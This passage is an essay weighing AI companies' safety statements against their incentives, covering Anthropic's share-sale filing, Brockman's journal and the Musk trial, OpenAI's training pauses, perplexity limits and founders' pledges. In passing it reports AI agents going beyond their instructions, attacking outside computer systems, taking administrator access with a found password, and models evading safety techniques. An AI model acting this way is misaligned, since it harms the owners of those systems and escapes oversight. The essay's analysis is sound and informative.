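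A company selling shares has a strong legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over a risk it left out. The warnings in Anthropic's share-sale filing may therefore not be a plain case of a company speaking against its interest. The filing tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, Facebook's parent company (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's lawyers would probably include extinction even if its executives thought it very unlikely. The company also has reasons to keep the tone calm, and Mowshowitz thinks it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

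The direction of the interest greatly affects the result. The table again starts from a 20% chance that the danger is real. The first row repeats the earlier example, and the numbers in the other two are also invented.

| The company's interest | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% |
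| Neither way | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% | 5% |
| Favours silence | 0.4 | 0.02 | 83% | 13% |

A listener who has no idea whether the company's interest favours warning or silence should estimate about 33%, which is much closer to the sceptical estimate of 25% than to 83%, though still above where she started. The midpoint, 54%, is too high because companies that gain from warnings give many more of them, so a warning she hears probably comes from one of those companies.

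### Critics, investors and rivals

The people who accuse AI companies of self-interest have interests too. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published a pair of essays on whether AI threatens humanity. One, by the AI researcher and author Nate Soares, argued that the threat is real. In the other, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Marx argued that frightening stories about AI bring the companies press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental. Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, and the essay was for paying subscribers.

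Marx and Soares each have an audience that expects a particular conclusion, and each would probably have reached it in most circumstances, so neither conclusion is worth much as testimony. It would be far more informative if Marx said that the companies were right about extinction, or if Soares said that they were exaggerating. But rejecting either essay because of who wrote it would be the genetic fallacy, since both contain arguments that readers can examine.

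Buying shares in an AI company puts money at risk, but it is strong evidence only that the buyer expects the price to rise. Someone who thought AI quite likely to cause a disaster in twenty years might still buy shares to sell in two. An investor with a large holding also has a reason to say that fears about AI are overblown, because new regulation could reduce the value of the shares. An investor who bets on share prices falling has the opposite incentive.

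Rival developers are among the few outsiders who understand the technology well enough to judge a company's safety claims, and they have a reason to judge them harshly. A rival's praise is therefore stronger evidence than its criticism. A developer that says a competitor tests its models more thoroughly gives its own customers a reason to leave.

Agreement between rivals is weaker evidence when they would gain from the same thing. Suppose two companies warn about the danger in the earlier example, each with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If they reached their views independently, the second warning would raise a listener's estimate from 25% to 31%. If the second company always warns when the first does, because both would benefit from the same rules or neither wants to look less responsible, the estimate should stay at 25%.

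## AI companies' safety statements set against their records

By the end of 2026, outsiders could compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety statements with a founder's private journal, what the companies did after making promises, and a filing that could get a company sued if it misled investors. People already read the statements in two established ways, each of which implies something about what the records should contain.

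### Advertising or alarm

The suspicious reading is that the warnings serve the company by advertising a powerful product and inviting rules that burden its rivals. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $50 million a year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half of it on the tests. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1%, and nothing extra if it already runs them.

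Karpf makes this charge against Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI down. He calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and objects that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

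The case for trusting these statements is that the fears came before the money, and that voicing them is bad for business because it invites regulation and may put off customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. It also explains why someone worried about AI would want a successful company. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those firms then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when the careful company is in the lead. If he is right, a sincere company would seek commercial success as part of its safety plan. An insincere company would seek it too, so Anthropic's success doesn't show whether he is sincere.

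If the suspicious reading is right, private papers should be mostly about money and position, and companies should drop their promises when keeping them gets expensive. If the trusting reading is right, the fears expressed in public should also appear in those papers, and companies should keep at least some expensive promises.

Much of what companies do could come from either sincere concern about safety or self-interest. A developer would ask the government to make its own safety tests compulsory if it believed in them, but also if it wanted to burden its rivals. Anthropic would reveal more about its motives by backing a rule that it did not yet meet, or one that made it pay for harm its products cause. Karpf mentions Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

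Amodei's change of mind about slowing down also fits both readings. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. But by then, on Karpf's account, Anthropic was also winning the race, and a leader has more to gain from slowing the race down. Amodei's reasons and his interests changed together, so we can't tell from his new position which of them changed his mind.

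### Greg Brockman's journal

A private journal seems like an ideal way to check a stated motive, since the writer has nobody to impress. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit, and its founders were arguing about how to raise far more money than donors were likely to give. Greg Brockman, now its president, kept a journal at the time. Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million, obtained it after he sued in 2024.

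*Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Brockman's notes as the most damaging evidence in Musk's case. In one entry, Brockman wrote that this was the founders' only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

In November 2017 Brockman considered whether to assure Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were setting up a "b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie". (A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) He also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". According to Roytburg, Brockman and Sam Altman had already given Musk that assurance at a meeting. Days later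 Brockman wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026). The company says Musk had asked Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, to commit to the non-profit and give him two more board seats, and that they never agreed. On this reading, Brockman wrote "cannot say" to explain why he wouldn't make a promise he might break. His remark about Musk's story would then describe what Musk could fairly say if the two co-founders accepted his terms and later converted OpenAI without him.

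The longer text makes this reading plausible. In the same entry Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him, and called the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI also published his unflattering line that "the true answer is that we want him out". But the company did not mention the billion dollars in its reply, and it cut part of the November entry. The public has read Brockman's private journal through extracts that each side in the lawsuit picked to help its own case.

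OpenAI also published notes of a September 2017 call that partly support both readings. Sutskever suggested that a new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. He said this privately, years before ChatGPT, which is evidence that OpenAI's founders didn't invent the danger to sell a product. But he offered it as "one formulation", and Musk, who by his own account provided most of OpenAI's cash, was on the call. Musk had just told the others they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". So even in private, the founders discussed the mission partly as something to present to other people. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports Brockman's later testimony that the non-profit mission had given OpenAI the "moral high ground"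 over competitors like Google DeepMind.

At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not given most of it to the company's non-profit foundation. According to Local News Matters, Brockman explained the 2017 entry by saying that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Using Brockman's own phrase, Molo also asked him whether he was "morally bankrupt" for gaining such a stake without donating $100,000 to OpenAI, and Brockman said he didn't think so.

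The 2017 entry is better evidence of what Brockman wanted than the size of his stake today is. But many people who believe in their work also wonder what it will earn them, so the entry is probably only weak evidence that he did not believe in his.

We would learn more from a choice where money and mission conflicted. Brockman came close to recording one in November 2017, when he ranked the founders' options, putting a b-corp first, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to do "our own thing" third. He put the non-profit above leaving, although it could not have made him a billionaire and a company of his own might have. That is some evidence that he cared about more than money, but it is weak, because starting again would have been risky and his first choice was the one that could satisfy both motives.

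### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after about two hours. They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

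People on both sides can overstate what the court did. The judge quoted Brockman's notes when she sent the case to trial in January, but she decided only that the two sides disagreed about facts that mattered to the case. The verdict in May didn't clear the founders of misleading Musk.

A ruling on the merits might not have settled the question of motive. The court would have asked whether the founders' messages to Musk created a charitable trust, and whether the founders later violated it. Sam Brunson, a professor of non-profit law, told Roytburg that it was hard to see how they had defrauded Musk unless they had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. A founder could keep such a promise for selfish reasons, or break it because he thought the mission needed more money.

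Musk's own motives are just as open to question. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk casting himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control and profit from the company. OpenAI says Musk told the founders in 2017 that he needed majority ownership and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. His rival AI company, xAI, would also have gained if the court had broken up OpenAI's business.

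### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped developing its models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause came in July, after news that its agents had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources into safety. The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case the agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information.

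Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If that is true, the pause is the sort of act a careless company would avoid. But outsiders don't know how far it set OpenAI back, and the harm may have been smaller than the quotation suggests. Two weeks before the pause, Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that OpenAI was short of computing power. Demand for its new model was so high that it had stopped accepting subscribers to its $200 plan. If a company can move chips from training to serving customers, a pause in training does it less harm during a shortage, and might even relieve the shortage.

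The timing also fits the suspicious reading, since a company in the news for rogue agents benefits from being seen to act. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026), on the Russian business station's website BFM.ru, doubted that OpenAI would really give its competitors time to catch up and thought publicity might be part of the reason.

On the other hand, OpenAI had little reason to fear that the White House would force it to stop. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, but President Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company that wanted only good publicity could also have announced a review and carried on training.

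OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It may have been entirely sincere, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether it kept this promise, because OpenAI decides when it is confident. If it had promised to wait until outside testers found that its agents stayed within their instructions in 999 of 1,000 trials, anyone could have checked whether it waited.

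### Anthropic's promises

In September 2026 Anthropic made a more specific promise, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have so that the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. In November Amodei wrote that they had begun work, so Anthropic seems to have started doing what it promised within about two months.

Karpf doubts that the arrangement will restrain the company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000, and expects that anyone doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. He compares the evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before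 Enron collapsed in scandal. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away.

So far Anthropic has kept the easy part of the promise. The rest will be harder to keep when evaluators find something that would delay a profitable model or embarrass the company. If Anthropic then lets them publish the finding and acts on it, Karpf's comparison with Enron's auditor will look unfair.

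Other commitments are too vague to judge. Around 2022, Amodei reportedly gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that no product Anthropic launched would meaningfully advance the frontier of AI. By 2026 Anthropic was at the front of the field, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds everyone up. Critics can call this a broken promise, though Anthropic never made a firm public one. The impression may still have helped Anthropic with people who worried about a race.

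Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its lead, to stay true to its mission. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could see how much it gave up and what it received in return. He adds that if he and his colleagues came to believe nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". The company would again be judging its own case, with a great deal of money at stake. The statement would mean more if Amodei said which findings would change his mind.

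### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing for its share sale became public on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX. Such lists are long because companies fear lawsuits, so comparing the filing with Amodei's public statements on the same subjects is more useful than counting pages.

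| Subject | Amodei's essays | The filing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents out of control | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet | AI systems could cause harm "independently and at scale without human intervention" |
| Speed and safety | Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed | Models may improve faster than Anthropic can develop safety measures |
| Learning from current models | They are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" | They are getting better at evading some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned |
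| Size of the danger | With the right choices, people can make the risks "very small" | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

The entries for the filing come from Nolan and from Mills, who covered it for Axios. Amodei's public warning about rogue agents was more vivid than the filing's and included a date. On the other three subjects, the filing was bleaker. That complicates Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic played down the danger to investors. But he was judging the tone of the whole document, and one bleak sentence among thousands may not have much effect.

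The audiences help explain the differences. Amodei's essays defend the decision to build AI, so he needs to argue that careful people can make it safe. The lawyers who worked on the filing had to protect Anthropic from investors who might later say nobody had warned them. So neither the essays nor the filing is a plain record of what Amodei thinks.

Anthropic also described many dangers to the world as dangers to its business. For example, it told investors that lagging safety measures could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The complaint is fair about what the public gets to read, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because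 the law requires a document addressed to investors.

The founders' letter to shareholders is a better test of the idea that fear attracts investors than the list of risks, because the founders had much more freedom over what to include than the lawyers did. They wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits and avoid the dangers. As Ortutay notes, they present the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. They do use the danger as a reason to back Anthropic, as a suspicious reader would expect. But the letter is much calmer than Amodei's essays, which suggests that the founders didn't expect frightening people to attract investors.

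The most useful statements in the filing are about past events. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight.

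Legal liability affects these two statements differently. Warnings are safe to make in a filing, and Amodei had already mentioned incidents at Anthropic in his September essay, so the company gave up little by admitting them again. Reassurance is riskier, because investors could sue if they learned that Anthropic had found such evidence and hidden it. The reassuring sentence therefore deserves more trust in a securities filing than in a blog post, at least as a report of what the company found, though its tests could have missed something.

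The filing also offers some support for the claim that Anthropic's principles put off customers. Nolan describes a dispute that began when the company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay buying or not buy at all. The refusal and the government's reaction to it might lose these customers, but it remains unclear whether talking about extinction has ever lost Anthropic a sale.

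### OpenAI's proposal for limits

OpenAI's call for limits on AI depends on a way to measure how capable a system is. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In training, a model first learns to guess the next fragment of a text, such as a word or part of one. Its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

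OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. When it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

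Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measures, and to stay within each limit until they can better understand and monitor what AI does. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

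Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures with his proposal and admitted that they would let competitors see where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. He also quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who pointed out that Anthropic had not revealed as much.

### Jared Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He then explained why he thought the measure was a poor basis for a limit.

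His main objection is that the loss depends only on the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, gives his examples, all OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
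| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equals, and it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Even honest developers would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. He admitted that his own company, Anthropic, uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

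He would keep the loss as one of several measures. The others would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work within the companies.

### What each reading makes of the exchange

A reader could be suspicious of OpenAI's plan because each company would score itself on its own private code, and The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in Altman and Brockman's essay. In a short commentary, Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". A reader could be just as suspicious of Kaplan, who criticized a measure chosen by a competitor and recommended evaluators of the kind that his own chief executive had been promoting since September.

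But people without a stake in either company agree with much of what Kaplan wrote. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that limiting perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. They also think developers could cheat, for example by building a model without the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They note that Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses, including that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture progress made after the first stage of training.

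In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would allow. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. So Kaplan's main objection looks sound and OpenAI's proposal could still do some good, whatever the motives behind them.

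The exchange of figures supports the trusting reading. Two fierce competitors each published numbers they had kept private, and Kaplan responded to an incomplete limit by asking for more measures, which would be harder to get around. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have praised the idea without publishing any figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different code, so nobody outside the companies can tell which would reach a given limit first. That makes it hard to say whose interests a limit would serve, and critics who say the proposal favours OpenAI, or that Kaplan's objections favour Anthropic, are guessing.

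The companies' next actions should be more informative, especially if they agree on a specific limit. Suppose they agree not to go below a loss of 0.70. If OpenAI's next model would only have reached 0.73, OpenAI can comply without giving anything up, so its compliance tells us nothing about its motives. If the model would have reached 0.69, OpenAI has to hold back something it could have sold. It would then argue for a looser limit, or put the effort into reinforcement learning and announce that it had complied, if the suspicious reading is right. If the trusting reading is right, OpenAI would hold the model back until it reached the safety milestone it had agreed to beforehand.

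Anthropic would face a similar test. Kaplan has said which measures he prefers, so the company could name a level of finished capability that it won't exceed and let somebody else measure it. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic supported limits in general but kept finding fault with every specific one.

Neither test works well if other developers refuse to join, because a sincere company and an insincere one could then both cross the limit and say that a more reckless rival would otherwise get ahead.

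## Acts that cost the speaker something, and checks that do not rely on motive

No developer has yet had to hold back a model it could have sold because of an agreed limit on AI. But a few people at AI companies, and one company, have had to choose between money and a belief they had stated. How much we can learn about their motives from such a choice depends on what they gave up, whether an insincere person would have done the same, and what else could explain it.

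### Equity for the freedom to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who compared what OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed about their models, quit OpenAI in April 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Futurism quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

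Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Futurism reports that he had to surrender them, but Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so to people who didn't sign. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo kept his shares, but that matters less for judging his motives than how much he expected to lose when he refused.

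Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI, though he may have been wrong to. An employee who simply disliked his boss could have signed, kept the money and found another job. Someone who hoped to become a professional critic of AI companies would have wanted the freedom to speak, but few people would risk most of their family's savings for that career.

The agreement also affected what the public could learn from everyone else. Suppose 20 people leave a company, eight of them because they think it is reckless, and seven of those eight sign. The public hears one critic and sees 19 people leave quietly. It can't tell the seven from the 12 who had no complaint, because the seven can't mention that they signed. One member of OpenAI's safety staff, when asked why he had resigned, answered "no comment".

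### Who can afford to leave

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal. Hinton gave up a job at 75, when most people have retired, and his scientific reputation was secure. He may well have left for the reason he gave, to talk freely about the dangers of AI, but someone who was just tired could have left too. Leaving probably did more to make what he said next credible, since Google no longer employed him.

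Leaving a company is less risky for people who are already rich. If two researchers each give up $2 million in shares, and one has $20 million in the bank while the other has a mortgage and a work visa, only the second has risked much. But a multimillionaire who stays presumably wants to be there, whereas the researcher with the visa may stay at a company she distrusts because she has no choice.

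A safety researcher who thinks her employer is careless may still have good reasons to stay. She can reasonably believe that her replacement would be worse, or that the tests she runs would stop without her. If everyone who worries about the danger resigns, the company keeps the people who don't. Even Joseph Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos for most of a year after he began to have doubts. Sincere people who stay will sometimes object to a launch or lose a promotion to someone more agreeable, but the public seldom hears about these sacrifices.

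### The founders' pledge

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth, just after Dario Amodei published a warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that each founder was then worth about $3.7 billion. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, a price that made each founder's roughly 240 million shares worth nearly $20 billion. At that price, a founder who keeps the promise in full would still have about $4 billion, more than his or her entire estimated fortune when the promise was made.

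The pledges aren't binding. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic, in its filing, calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. She also describes two other sources of money for charity.

| Source | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at the $83 price | Founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
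| Employees' pledges | $23 billion, before matching gifts from the company | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion, or 5% of the company | Anthropic has moved the shares to a company it wholly owns, with no timetable for grants |

A pledge costs people no money until they pay it, though breaking it later would embarrass them. It is too early to blame the founders for not paying, because the rules of the share sale stop them from selling their shares. If they are still deciding on recipients in 2030, that will be a bad sign.

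The founders stood to gain from their pledge, which gave them an answer to critics who accuse them of greed and came in the year they sold shares to the public. But their interest in giving seems to be old. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells Jared Kaplan's story of sharing a car with Amodei when they were doctoral students and discussing which charities could do the most good. Kaplan joked that they had had "so much largesse" to hand out. He told the story only in 2025, but it would be an odd thing to invent.

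A founder who gives away everything he pledged shows only that he doesn't want most of the money for himself. Someone who wanted to win the race, or to control the most important technology of the age, could give away 80% of his shares without much regret. The founders' control doesn't depend on those shares. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), one special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however little of the company they own.

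The pledge also does not remove the financial conflict. Suppose a safety test delays a model and the founders' shares fall in value by $10 billion, of which the founders lose $2 billion and the charities lose $8 billion. A founder who cares about malaria or animal welfare may mind the charities' loss more than their own, and can then feel that rushing the test is generous. The Public Benefit Fund adds to this pressure, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half.

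About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its programme for donating shares. The company donates up to three shares for each one an employee pledges, which makes giving more attractive. But people who cared only about money wouldn't give away their shares, even with that match.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to help with mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the resulting dispute, which it warned investors about, put at risk a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and wanted military contractors and the firms they work with to stop all business with it. The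 government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

Anthropic went to court, and a California judge temporarily blocked the government's action. But in April an appeals court in Washington left the supply-chain risk label in place while it considered the case, even though it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In August Judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful. A week later a Pentagon official said it still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

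The contract was a small loss. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $200 million was little more than a day's revenue by then. The order to contractors was far more dangerous, because many large American companies do some work for the military. Semafor mentions fears that Anthropic could become "an industry pariah" and lose customers outside defence. Anthropic sued, although a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to give way.

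Anthropic may also have had self-interested reasons for refusing. It competes for engineers, and some might have left if it had given in, as several did at Google over Project Maven. It may have expected to win in court, or thought that its other customers would admire it. These motives can't be ruled out, but acting on any of them still meant risking a great deal of business on an uncertain result. The dispute is probably the best public evidence that Anthropic will accept a large risk to keep a limit it has set.

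But it is evidence only about those two limits. Anthropic had sought military work and objected to only part of it, and a company could keep its limits on surveillance while rushing its safety tests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". She is referring to competition from Chinese models that answer almost any question, which might tempt American companies to relax their safeguards.

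Judge Lin also had to assess a stated motive, the Pentagon's claim that it feared for national security. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found this inconsistent with the Pentagon's conduct, since it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". She could reach that view without private evidence such as a diary, because the officials' conduct made little sense if they believed what they said.

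### When advisers admit a conflict

Most people who work on AI will never face a choice as public as these, so a society that wants safe AI also needs protections that work whatever the builders' motives are. The simplest is to make people disclose their financial interests, in the hope that listeners will then discount what they hear by the right amount.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students, who tried to value six jars of coins worth between $10 and $30. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely and then suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others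 when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note in large type under the advice told the estimator that the adviser profited from high guesses.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

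Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but their estimates moved only about $2.50 further from it, and that change could be due to chance. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had fair warning.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but disclosure made individual guesses less accurate because they varied more. The students also tended to undervalue coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the true value. Cain therefore compared the guesses with what advisers who had no conflict privately thought the jars were worth, and disclosure still made the errors larger.

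A second experiment, with 261 people, used local houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and about $255,000 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another of Cain's studies, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% above or below the true figure. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, but the warnings made no measurable difference.

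Later research is less one-sided. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

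The students knew which way the advice was biased, but listeners often can't tell this when an AI executive who owns shares talks about danger. Nobody has tested whether executives exaggerate more after mentioning their shares. Executives should still disclose such interests, because regulators and journalists can use the information to decide what to investigate, even if an ordinary listener can't correct for the bias.

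### Protecting people who report a danger

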